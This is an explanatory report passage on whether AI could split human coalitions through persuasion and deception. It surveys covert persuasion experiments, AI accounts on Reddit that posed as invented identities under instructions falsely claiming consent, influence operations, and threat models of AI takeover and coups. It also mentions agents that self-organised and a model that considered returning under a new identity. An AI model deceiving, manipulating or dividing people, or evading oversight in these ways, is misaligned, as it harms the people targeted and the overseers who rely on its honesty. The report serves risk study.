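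*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators, and that groups were less divided on the issue afterwards. The AI's first drafts weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, while its revised drafts gave the minority more than its share. That extra weight matters for holding a coalition together, because the members most likely to leave are often those who feel outvoted.

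People who agree on a statement may not stay allied, and some critics doubt that agreement is the right aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes the scholar Volpe's objection that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason for themselves. Consensus could also cause practical problems for a strike committee. If a mediator smooths over a real conflict about who will operate the new machines, that conflict may return at a worse time.

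Mediation is harder when people have a personal dispute. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), someone walked away from 47% of 55 disputes with an AI mediator and 58% of 50 with a human mediator. With so few disputes, this difference could easily be due to chance. There is better evidence that the AI calmed people down. Negative emotion fell after its messages but did not fall significantly after a human mediator's. In disputes where a good deal could benefit both sides, the AI also helped them gain more in total.

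### Why the same ability serves both ends

A mediator and a divider both need to predict how different people will react to a proposal, but they use the prediction differently. Suppose a model makes the following estimates for the two unions.

| Proposed demand | Dockers in favour | Crane drivers in favour |
|---|---|---|
| The same percentage rise for everyone | 70% | 65% |
| A larger rise for the lowest paid | 75% | 40% |
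| Training so that dockers can operate the new machines | 90% | 15% |

A mediator would put forward the first demand, because it has majority support in both unions. Someone trying to break the strike would get the committee to discuss the third, which divides the unions by 75 percentage points. The Habermas Machine searches for proposals that both sides would support, while Deng and colleagues' models search for questions that divide them. Switching from one goal to the other would require a different rule for selecting proposals, but the predictions could stay the same. It would therefore be hard to remove a model's ability to find divisive questions without also making it a worse mediator.

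The two uses differ in how much secrecy they need. A mediator can show both unions the same statement and invite them to criticise it. A divider who tells each union a different story fails if the unions compare what they were told. A rule that both unions must receive the same messages would therefore hinder the divider far more than the mediator, but it would not stop someone from openly raising a divisive question.

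Dividing a coalition may also be easier than holding it together, because a mediator has to satisfy every party the coalition needs, while a divider can succeed by getting one of them to leave. But allies usually have reasons to stay together that are unrelated to the latest message, and a divider has to overcome those reasons.

A trusted mediator would be well placed to divide a coalition. The Habermas Machine asks participants what they object to, and a mediator between the unions would similarly learn which concessions each might refuse. If the port company secretly controlled that mediator, it would have the information it needed to divide the unions and a way to pass messages between them. Before accepting an AI mediator, the unions would need to know who runs it and who can read what they tell it.

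## Reaching real political factions

In most persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to talk to an AI, so the results don't show whether anyone would listen unpaid. An outsider trying to split a party or a union would have to get its members' attention and then compete with people they already trust. The attempt would fail if the members worked out who was behind the messages. The few tests outside the laboratory have mostly found smaller effects, though hardly any involved organised groups.

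### Eight weeks of covert argument

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla built a chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants spent four weeks getting familiar with it through paid tasks such as planning trips. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks and paid everyone to have at least ten conversations a week.

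In the covert group, the chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, people in one of those groups each had a single conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

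The researchers measured the results in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. One standard deviation here was about 1.4 points on a five-point scale.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in opinion (points on the five-point scale) | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 pp | 21 pp |
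| Typical number of words about basic income in a conversation | 54 | 212 |

The covert effect was only just distinguishable from zero, and the 1 percentage point change in support could easily be due to chance. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was building over time.

The chatbot could persuade people who talked to it. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with it and told it to take a favourable view with some of them. Those participants' opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

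### Why the open conversation did more

After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the covert group. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, which helped raise the share to 60% by the end. Even so, the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. Velez and colleagues had chosen the subject because it fits into ordinary talk about jobs and money. Immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations on the platform and abortion in 0.04%.

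The rarity of the intended argument explains only part of the difference. The covert instructions raised the share of people who heard it by 51 percentage points. If hearing it had moved those people as much as the open conversation did, the average effect would have been about 0.18 standard deviations. The actual average effect was 0.034, or 0.068 for each person the argument reached.

The arguments they heard were also short and often weeks old by the final survey. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. In the large British study of 2025, about 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect faded at that rate, it would still be about four times as large as the covert one. Timing therefore explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

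More passing remarks might not have helped. Velez and colleagues used participants' earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings. The top third later had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but their opinions didn't change any more than the bottom third's.

People in the covert group were slightly more likely than users of the ordinary chatbot to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. The covert group used the chatbot about as much as the others during the study, but everyone had a financial reason to use it.

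The researchers conclude that a company would have trouble making its chatbot both persuasive and discreet, since arguing more often or more forcefully would make the attempt to persuade easier to detect. Outsiders could also detect it by asking a public chatbot the same questions over time and comparing the answers, but they couldn't use this method to check messages that an AI agent sends privately to a few people.

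The study did not test the case most relevant to a divided coalition. Few people discuss basic income with a chatbot, but a union official who uses one to draft letters and prepare for meetings would mention the union's allies every day. A manipulative chatbot would have far more chances to damage those alliances, and the official would be asking for its advice about them. The experiment also tested opinions about a policy, and its results don't show whether suspicion of another group would be easier or harder to create.

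### A covert test on Reddit

Another covert experiment didn't need to attract people's attention because it took place where they had asked for arguments. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion there, invite others to change it, and award a "delta" to comments that succeed.

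The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI's comments earned deltas three to six times as often as people's comments. The AI personalised some comments using another model's guesses about the poster's age, sex, politics and other characteristics. These earned deltas 18% of the time, barely more than the 17% for generic AI comments.

To support its arguments, the AI posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. Its instructions falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, apparently so that the model would not refuse. According to the draft, nobody on the forum suggested that an AI had written the comments.

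The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. They objected that the researchers had manipulated people without their consent, sometimes on painful subjects, and had broken the forum's rule against undisclosed AI content. The researchers replied that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it and that asking for consent would have made the experiment impossible. The university issued a formal warning, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

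The draft is weak evidence about how much better than people the AI was, because the researchers did not randomly assign posts to human or AI commenters and other scientists never had a full paper to examine. The draft is stronger evidence that AI accounts can take part in a large community for months without members noticing.

The experiment's setting limits what it implies for factions. Members of r/ChangeMyView have agreed to listen to strangers, and they gain approval for changing their minds, whereas a party member who publicly changes their mind may lose friends. The use of invented identities may be more applicable to factions, since AI swarms would also rely on posing as insiders.

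### Feeding both sides of a dispute

People were setting real political factions against each other before language models could. In May 2016, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran thousands of fake social media accounts, used a Facebook page called Heart of Texas to announce a protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston against the "Islamization" of Texas. Another of the agency's pages, United Muslims of America, called a rally in support of the centre at the same place and time. Real people came to both and shouted at each other across the street. Richard Burr, the chairman of the US Senate Intelligence Committee, later said that promoting the two events had cost about $200.

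The crowds were small, however, and the operation drew on an existing conflict between people with strong views about Islam in Texas. The Houston case shows that a remote operator with two false identities can bring opponents face to face, but nobody has shown that relations between the two groups were worse a month later.

AI companies have since found operations that used their models in a similar way. OpenAI's June 2025 threat report described one of Chinese origin, which it named "Uncle Spam". Its operators used ChatGPT to write posts on both sides of divisive American political questions and to create profile pictures for the fake accounts. The posts attracted little engagement. Ben Nimmo, who led OpenAI's investigations, said that the operations in the report had generally not gained more engagement by using AI.

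Two months earlier, Anthropic had reported on a commercial service that used Claude to manage more than 100 fake political accounts on Facebook and X for several clients. Claude wrote comments and decided when each account should comment on, like or share a post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their content went viral. The operators seem to have preferred long-lasting, moderate-sounding accounts to sudden popularity, so viral posts are a poor measure of whether they met their clients' goals.

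Operators have had trouble finding an audience since the first of these reports. OpenAI's initial report, from 2024, covered five operations and used a six-point scale to rate how far each had spread beyond its own accounts. Tadepalli notes that none scored above 2. Many of them used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

These reports cover only operations that the companies caught, and clumsy operations are probably easier to catch. The reports show that people already use AI to take both sides of a dispute. They contain no evidence that this has split a faction, and the companies did not measure whether readers came to trust each other less.

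### Attention as the bottleneck

Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, argues that being persuasive is now easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a settled view is harder still. Tadepalli largely agrees and adds that experiments select people who are willing to listen, and that participants treat the AI as a trusted source by default.

Estimates of campaign costs support this. Simon cites research estimating that, including the cost of reaching people, AI conversations cost $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Writing the arguments now costs almost nothing, so the saving would have been far greater than a quarter to a half if writing had been the main expense.

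Those who do pay attention also hear from many other people. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* describes one more message during an election as "another drop in the ocean" because voters already receive so many. It adds that AI content might have more effect where little information is available. This could matter for a coalition. The dockers read about pay and pensions from dozens of sources, but perhaps nobody has told them what the crane drivers discussed with the company last week, so they would have little other information to check a rumour about it against.

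Existing habits and loyalties also limit an outsider's influence. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that most people will continue to follow little political news, and that AI is more likely to reinforce their habits than to change them. People who seek out politics tend to have the firmest opinions, so loyal party members are hard to convert. But reinforcing what people already think could still deepen an existing quarrel.

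Distrust of AI is another obstacle. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told Axios in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that left and right seem to agree on not trusting it. In the same article, the legal scholar Nathaniel Persily worries less about people believing fakes than about bad actors dismissing real evidence as fake. Doubts about real evidence could harm a coalition, because allies can usually defeat a rumour by talking to each other, but that works less well if Amir suspects that Bella's reassuring voice message is fake.

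### What happened in the 2026 US midterms

The November 2026 midterms were the first large test of these arguments with recent models. *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* predicted that Republicans would use AI more than Democrats and might gain a systematic advantage if the technology worked even partly as promised.

Campaigns used AI to make advertisements for the 2026 midterms. Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) counted $137 million of spending on these advertisements by mid-October. Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the total reached $187 million, more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 elections. Deck attributes 90% of the advertisements to groups affiliated with the Republicans, and Tadepalli attributes about 90% of the spending to Republicans, so the use of AI was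 very one-sided by either measure.

The Republicans then did badly and lost the Senate. James Talarico, one of the candidates opponents most often imitated in fake videos, won a Texas Senate seat for the Democrats. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use the technology.

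Tadepalli also argues that if AI advertising had moved many voters late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Stevenson (2026), in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*, found errors in the same direction in several important contests, the largest over nine points, though states were still counting votes.

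This inference is weaker than it looks. *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did in 2026* (Morris, 2026) found that national polls had put Democrats about nine points ahead, when they were on course to win by about 14. Morris blames most of the error on pollsters' guesses about who would vote. If he is right, the error is little evidence of whether anyone changed their mind. Advertisements that ran for weeks would also have affected the polls. And nobody randomly assigned AI advertising to some states and withheld it from others, so the result does not rule out that Republicans would have lost by more without it.

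The advertisements are also a poor test of AI conversation. A campaign that makes a video with AI is producing an ordinary advertisement more cheaply, whereas the persuasion experiments found large effects when people could exchange arguments with the model.

Text messages come closer to that. Several companies sold chatbots that answered voters' questions on a candidate's behalf. The Republican strategist Eric Wilson says in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* that a person almost always wrote and sent the first message, and the AI took over if the voter replied. One company, Vector Political, told NPR that 5 to 10% of people responded and that 10 to 20% of those exchanged ten or more texts. By the summer it had sent 2.5 million messages and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every hundred messages.

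Another campaign did worse. According to Tadepalli, only 1.7% of the voters it contacted replied, and 10 to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. For every 100,000 voters contacted, that would be 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. Even if each long conversation moved support by 21 points, as the open conversation about basic income did, the campaign would gain only about 36 to 71 votes. Opinions about candidates are probably harder to change, so the real gain would be smaller.

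A few dozen votes could decide a strike ballot or a party's choice of local candidate, though hardly ever a Senate race. But small groups have fewer people to contact, so an outsider who sent unsolicited texts to an organisation's 1,000 members would get only about 17 replies at the same rate. The outsider would do better to approach a few members who had already shown signs of doubt.

The elections are good evidence that access to persuasive AI does not by itself produce a landslide for the campaign that uses it most. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, July 2025) had reached a similar conclusion from the 2024 elections, in which older sources of influence overshadowed generative AI. None of this evidence measures attempts to divide a faction from within.

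### Successes that nobody has noticed

One reply to Simon and Tadepalli is that successful manipulation would go unrecorded. *AI and the Future of American Politics* warned that the most important uses of AI in the midterms might not become known until 2027 or later. Its example is Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, which publicly played down its use of data while investing heavily in digital advertising and working with Cambridge Analytica, a company that exploited voters' social media data.

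The lack of known cases is better evidence against mass persuasion by AI than against quiet attempts to divide a small group. Elections produce counts, polls and scrutiny, so a large change in public opinion would be hard to miss, even if its cause were unclear. But a coalition that falls apart after a few private messages looks much like one that fell apart by itself. Still, undetected cases can't count as evidence that such attempts work, because that would make the claim impossible to refute.

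Researchers could narrow the uncertainty by looking for attempts instead of successes. AI companies can see their users' requests and could report how often someone asks a model to set named allies against each other. They could not see requests to models that people run on their own computers.

### Leaders instead of crowds

Mass persuasion may also be the wrong test, because a few leaders can often make decisions for a whole faction. An outsider who wants to end the dockers' alliance with the crane drivers might need to convince only Amir and two members of his committee. The low reply rates of mass texting matter much less when the outsider can spend weeks preparing to approach one person.

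At least one attempt has targeted senior politicians directly. In mid-2025, someone used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress on the messaging app Signal. An American official said the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated, but the impostor did get into senior politicians' private channels, which is the hardest step for mass campaigns.

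Leaders have protections that ordinary voters lack. Their staff screen their messages, they expect rivals to deceive them, and they can often telephone the person a rumour concerns. Some are also experienced negotiators, and no large experiment has tested whether AI can persuade people like them. The studies of canvassers and debaters tested experts as persuaders, not as targets. For now, the argument that elites matter more is a good reason to be cautious about the midterm evidence, but little evidence directly supports it.

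### People who come to the AI for advice

An AI doesn't have to compete for the attention of someone who has asked it a question. Hendrix (2026) notes in *AI Meets the US Midterm Elections* that millions of people now get election information from chatbots. *A debrief from Higher Ground's California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (Higher Ground Labs, 2026) describes a poll in which 15% of voters planned to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. Another 62% said they would use Google's search engine, which places AI-written summaries above the other results. Higher Ground Labs invests in campaign technology, so it has an interest in such findings.

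In the last week of September 2026, elections or voting made up about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude, and requests for advice on how to vote about 0.01%, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. These low shares are compatible with the previous finding, though they seem to conflict with it. A person may have hundreds of conversations about recipes and spreadsheets and one about an election, and that one could still affect a vote.

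Someone can influence this advice without controlling the chatbot. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study of how chatbots present the two parties' economic policies. The chatbots explained the Republican case more coherently, and the study suggests that they are more likely to repeat a message coherently when a party uses it consistently in its campaign material, official records and press coverage. An outsider could try this with a story about a faction by publishing it in many places where a chatbot would find it. The study doesn't show that readers believed what the chatbots told them.

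Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often used AI services for a second opinion, which drew criticism at home. An AI system that a leader chooses to consult already has the leader's attention and much of the trust it would need to influence them.

If officials of both unions used the same assistant, whoever controlled it could exploit their trust as a dishonest mediator could. The unions could test for this by asking it identical questions and comparing the answers. The test would be less useful if the assistant also read each union's private files, because honest advice based on different files would also differ.

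## How large the risk is

The field experiments found small effects, but nobody has tested a system with the capabilities or the access to leaders that accounts of AI takeover assume. Estimates of the risk therefore rest mostly on argument. Those who expect a catastrophe point to advantages that no human manipulator has had. Sceptics reply that human groups have defences, and that some of the AI's advantages would also help the people it is trying to divide.

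### The case that it could be catastrophic

An AI could talk to every faction at once. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* estimates that if AI systems become as efficient as the human brain by 2030, a company could run 1 to 10 billion copies of a system, each working about five times as many hours as a person. Ten factions form 45 pairs. A human envoy can work on the relationships within only a few of these pairs, while an AI could assign several copies to each.

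The copies could also share a record of every conversation. Liars often get caught because they forget what they told someone or contradict a teammate, and a shared record would prevent many of these mistakes. The AI would still have to work out what each listener believes about the others, and current models often get this wrong when beliefs are deeply nested, such as what one person thinks a second person thinks a third believes.

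Rivalry over AI gives factions a reason to accept an AI's help even if they distrust it. A discussion of *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that leaders who treat their AI as an adversary will act more slowly and may lose to competitors who don't. It also predicts that leaders will usually benefit from believing their AI, so the danger is that they fail to notice the rare advice that serves the AI instead. The AI could also influence leaders indirectly, through close allies, constituents and social media.

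An AI system may not need to win over many people. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Keeping those forces out is a form of divide and rule, because the rest of the army could usually defeat a few battalions if it acted together.

Automation could reduce the number further. Forethought (2026) imagines a military in which AI systems turn a commander's general orders into instructions for thousands of machines. Soldiers are a safeguard because they can hesitate or refuse, which the machines that replace them may not do. A plotter would then have to compromise only the few people or systems at the top. However, persuasion would matter less, since someone who could hack those systems wouldn't have to persuade anyone.

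Linch (2026), who writes for Forethought, considers superhuman manipulation a key capability in many of the earliest and most probable routes to an AI takeover in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*. The standard is an AI substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, not one capable of hypnosis or irresistible arguments. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* also argues that a modest advantage over people could be enough, partly because widely used AI systems would give whoever controls them so much leverage.

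### What would hold an AI back

The simplest defence is for factions to tell each other what the AI has told them. Suppose an AI tells conflicting stories to several factions, and each pair of factions independently has a 5% chance of discovering the conflict. The chance that at least one pair discovers it is 14% with three factions (three pairs) and 90% with ten (45 pairs). Talking to more factions therefore increases the AI's risk of getting caught, even though it also gives the AI more opportunities to manipulate them.

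An AI can avoid this problem by telling the truth selectively, since true statements don't contradict each other. Factions with a long quarrel may also dismiss a warning from the other side as another trick. In Cason and Mui's experiment, private messages reduced the leaders' attempts but did not stop them. However, an AI that sticks to the truth can only exploit quarrels where it has true facts to work with.

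Each side could also have its own AI adviser to check claims, look for signs of manipulation and suggest questions for the other side. This would remove much of an AI's advantage over an unaided person. Karnofsky replies that the advisers might all share the same aims. Even if they don't, many factions might use the same model or closely related ones, so that one weakness affects them all. Forethought therefore recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

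Governments already rely on human advisers who have their own interests, and democracies have survived. But leaders can usually check one expert against another, and they often understand the issue well enough to judge a dispute. Neither safeguard works as well if the advisers are AI systems that understand the subject far better than any human does. Disagreement about the size of the risk is partly about how quickly events will move. A leader who would commission a second opinion if given a month to decide may have to accept the first if they fear an attack within the hour.

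Exposure would also destroy trust in the AI. Markus Zijlstra advises that lies in Diplomacy must be rare to be effective, which suggests that an AI could not play factions against each other for long. It might not have to. The conquistadors, for example, broke their treaties with their allies only after winning. An AI could also return under a new identity, as Mythos 5 considered doing. But a single betrayal is enough only if it leaves the victims unable to respond, and a new identity would have no record to give leaders a reason to trust it.

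Influence is also hard to scale up. *Risks from AI persuasion* finds no clear example of an easy method that works on large numbers of people. Its evolutionary explanation is that people who changed their behaviour in important ways after brief contact with untrustworthy strangers would have fared badly. The discussion of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* adds that persuading others has long affected people's reproductive success. If so, evolution may have already made humans good persuaders, leaving less room for AI to overtake them.

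The evolutionary argument applies to strangers, but an AI might not remain a stranger. *Risks from AI persuasion* suggests that friends and partners influence people much more than campaigns do, and that this kind of influence is limited by the time it takes. An AI that spends hours a day with someone could therefore have a large effect without superhuman skill. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, similarly attributes the models' influence to evidence and argument, and thinks any disruption would come from making ordinary conversation available on a large scale.

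Neither side has good evidence about relationships that last for years, since even the covert chatbot experiment lasted only eight weeks.

### Whether people would unite against an AI

The conquistadors succeeded partly because their opponents never formed a lasting alliance against them. Unlike the Aztecs and Incas, modern factions can talk to each other within minutes, know the history of earlier conquests, and have discussed the possibility of an AI takeover for years. Surprise would therefore help an AI less than it helped the Spaniards, although a language model's training data also includes the history of those conquests.

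People may find it harder to tell whom to unite against when the threat is an AI. The Spaniards were visibly foreign, whereas an AI may be a product that people's own employers or governments bought. A minister might see it as part of the ministry's staff. People who depend on it for their work would have to agree that it was the enemy, and they would probably want strong evidence first.

Knowing about the danger doesn't guarantee unity either. Suppose two rival states suspect that their AI systems are misaligned. Both would be safer if they both switched the systems off, but a state that does so alone may fall behind its rival. This is another stag hunt, and an AI advising either government could try to make that government less confident that the other will switch its systems off.

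The Tlaxcalans helped the Spaniards because they considered Tenochtitlan the greater threat. Two nuclear powers might likewise each consider the other a greater threat than an AI. But an AI would need computers, electricity and, for now, people to maintain them. A coalition could cut these off without matching the AI in everything else.

The risk depends heavily on how many factions have to join this coalition. Cortés recovered from his defeat in Tenochtitlan because one state took him in. If a single government could shelter an AI and supply enough computers to keep it running, nearly every government would have to cooperate against it. But if the AI needed chips from factories in several countries, a much smaller coalition might be enough.

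### Whether the AIs would be divided

People might also be able to turn AI systems against one another. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) found that groups of AI agents can split into factions for no good reason (*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*).

Researchers put 9 to 25 agents together in two games. The agents ran on three to five small, freely available models, including versions of Qwen, Gemma and GPT-OSS. In Leader Election, the group had to choose a leader with at least 75% of the votes. In Exclusion, it had to vote members out, each by roughly a two-thirds majority, until only a few remained. Every round, each agent voted and sent a message to two others. The group succeeded or failed together, so no agent gained by favouring its own kind.

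Some groups knew which model family each agent belonged to, some received false, shuffled labels, and some had no labels. The researchers recorded how often agents adopted the choices of other agents that had written to them, and used this to find clusters that tended to agree. They then measured how closely the clusters matched the labels. A score near 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect match.

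| What agents were told | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True labels | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |

For groups without labels, the score compares the clusters with the agents' real families. It stayed close to 0, so these agents did not sort themselves by model. When the labels were false, the clusters followed the false labels. Factions formed even when the researchers replaced the family names with colours. Psychologists have found similar behaviour in people, who may favour their own group even when an experimenter assigned the groups arbitrarily.

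Labels made the groups less effective. On average, labelled groups took 30% more rounds and generated 55% more text to reach a decision, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%.

This counts against the assumption that AI systems would automatically side with each other against people. It also suggests that they could be disrupted easily by telling each agent which company made the others. These labels caused friction, but the groups still succeeded most of the time. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding the labels from the agents to prevent that friction, and an AI organising a conspiracy could easily do the same.

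All the agents in the experiment shared one aim, so it doesn't show what would happen if their aims differed. It also gives little reassurance about many copies of a single model, which would all carry the same label. In the game So Long Sucker, four copies of Gemini agreed to take turns winning. Del Giudice and colleagues also mention a case reported by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. In that case, about 700 of 1,200 separately launched agents organised themselves on a shared message board and gave one another roles and tasks that nobody had designed.

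How well humans could exploit divisions between AI systems depends largely on who controls communication. The Aztecs could seldom speak to a discontented Spanish captain in private. The operators of an AI system, however, can question each copy separately, read the messages between copies and offer one copy something in return for information about the others. They will lose much of this advantage if they leave the monitoring to the same AI systems.

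### Why estimates differ so much

Some of the disagreement comes from combining several uncertain steps. The claim requires an AI to predict people, persuade them, deceive them, manage alliances, divide groups, reach real factions and have a reason to do all this. If the steps were independent, the chance that all seven succeed would be the product of their individual chances.

| Chance of each step | Chance of all seven |
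|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.21 |
| 0.7 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.008 |

Someone who thinks each step is very likely puts the overall risk at about 50%, while someone who gives each step a 50% chance puts it below 1%. A difference of less than a factor of two on each step becomes a difference of about a factor of 60 in the result.

The steps are not independent, though. An AI that is very good at predicting people will probably also be good at persuading and deceiving them. Suppose there is an even chance that advanced AI has great social skill, and that each step has a 0.9 chance of success if it does and a 0.1 chance if it doesn't. The average chance for each step is still 0.5, but the chance that all seven succeed is now about 0.24, some 30 times the figure for independent steps. Nearly all of that 0.24 comes from the case in which the AI is skilled.

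An AI system may also need fewer steps. If a human client supplies the motive and the contacts, and the factions are already enemies, only four steps remain. If each step has a 0.5 chance of succeeding, the chance that all four succeed is about 0.06.

Repeated attempts raise the total risk further. If each attempt has a 0.008 chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeds is about 55%. But when people discover a failed attempt, they become more careful, so later attempts would be less likely to work.

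Other considerations make the risk smaller than these figures. An AI that succeeds in all seven steps has only divided some real groups. Most broken coalitions do limited damage, and for a catastrophe, the AI or its client would have to turn the division into power that nobody could take back. Some steps may also interfere with each other. For example, an AI that contacts more factions is harder to keep secret.

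People also disagree because they are estimating different things. Tadepalli and Simon mostly discuss what current systems do to voters, while Linch is most concerned about systems that don't exist yet, so both views could be right. The two questions are linked by how far AI will improve at tasks whose results are hard to check. Tadepalli regards persuasion as an unusual chance to test this, because it is a vague skill that researchers can still compare with real outcomes. Tadepalli takes the weak results outside the laboratory as a warning against assuming that progress in areas such as mathematics will carry over to such skills.

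### Forethought's estimate of current ability

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for Forethought in October, tried to estimate AI's overall skill at persuasion. Linch defines persuasion broadly, including deception, building relationships and changing what people think others believe. The estimate uses four levels: a typical person, a typical professional doing their own job, the best people in the world, and superhuman. Linch's best guess is that AI in mid-2026 was between the typical person and the typical professional.

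In the December article, Linch puts AI between professionals and the best humans in laboratory conversations, but keeps a lower estimate for the real world. The estimates differ because experiments test what language models do best, which is arguing in writing for a few minutes about a set topic. Professional persuaders also maintain relationships for years, choose whom to approach and build movements.

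Linch argues in part that if AI systems were good at manipulating people, the effects should be easier to see. Programmers have adopted AI tools very widely, but people in sales, marketing and diplomacy seem to use them about as much as other office workers do. Linch admits that this is an impression and that direct measurements are lacking. As of March 2026, unsolicited sales emails written by AI still appeared to do worse than those written by people. AI agents also seem to trick people into giving them access much less often than they hack computers directly. This could mean that they are bad at tricking people, or that hacking is easier.

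Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI's contractors rated GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. In the covert Reddit experiment, AI accounts reached the 98th percentile of users at changing people's minds. Linch suggests that laboratory tests may understate what a model can do when it is free to lie. But the two percentiles aren't directly comparable, because the first rates the quality of arguments and the second is based on how often people said their opinions had changed.

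Another example is "Spiralism", a loose quasi-religious movement that grew out of conversations between people and GPT-4o. The model encouraged users to post text online that led other copies of it to adopt the same persona, and these copies attracted further users. Linch points out that most would-be prophets never gain as many followers. But the movement attracted people who were open to it, which is much easier than splitting a particular chosen group.

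Linch also sees no sudden rise in persuasive ability since GPT-4o. That fits the political persuasion studies better than the conspiracy theory experiments, in which the newer models that complied raised belief more than standard GPT-4o did. The comparison is inexact because the participants differed, but it suggests that at least one harmful kind of persuasion has improved noticeably.

The Forethought assessment judges it very unlikely that AI is already running large persuasion campaigns in secret. Large operations leave traces even when their organisers hide them, and it is implausible that current models are good enough at strategy and long-term planning to run such campaigns. This argument does not cover an AI quietly approaching a few leaders.

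Linch knows of no experiments on what the assessment calls organisational persuasion, steering an institution's decisions rather than one person's opinions or the whole public's. This kind matters most for dividing factions, so the estimate is less informative about divide and rule than about persuasion in general.

In the December article, Linch also writes that superhuman persuasion now seems somewhat less likely to come before fully automated AI research, after METR reported in November that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Altman had expected persuasion to come early. If automated research comes first, an AI might have other routes to power by the time it could outmanoeuvre the best politicians, and it would depend less on people.

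### How developers and regulators treat manipulation

Developers disagree about whether manipulation is among the most serious risks. Google DeepMind added it to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets critical capability levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, likely causing severe harm.

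In November 2025, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro, which is almost a year older than Gemini 4, had not reached this level. The study by Akbulut and colleagues, which included Google DeepMind researchers, found that a model told to manipulate people could change what they believed and did. Using more manipulative tactics did not reliably make it more successful, so a safety test needs to measure effects as well as tactics.

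OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The original framework had tracked it alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The company said it would address persuasion in other ways, including rules for how its models behave, a ban on using them for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

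The revised framework concentrates on risks that meet several criteria, including that the harm be sudden or irreversible. A gradual loss of trust between two parties would hardly qualify, but a coup that it made possible might. OpenAI's other measures also fit the weaker form of the claim better than the strong one. For example, a ban on political campaigning can stop a party strategist from using a model, but a misaligned AI would have no reason to comply with it.

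The European Union treats manipulation as a serious risk. Its AI Act bans systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show they meet the Act's requirements for general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models can sign its safety chapter, which commits them to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation.

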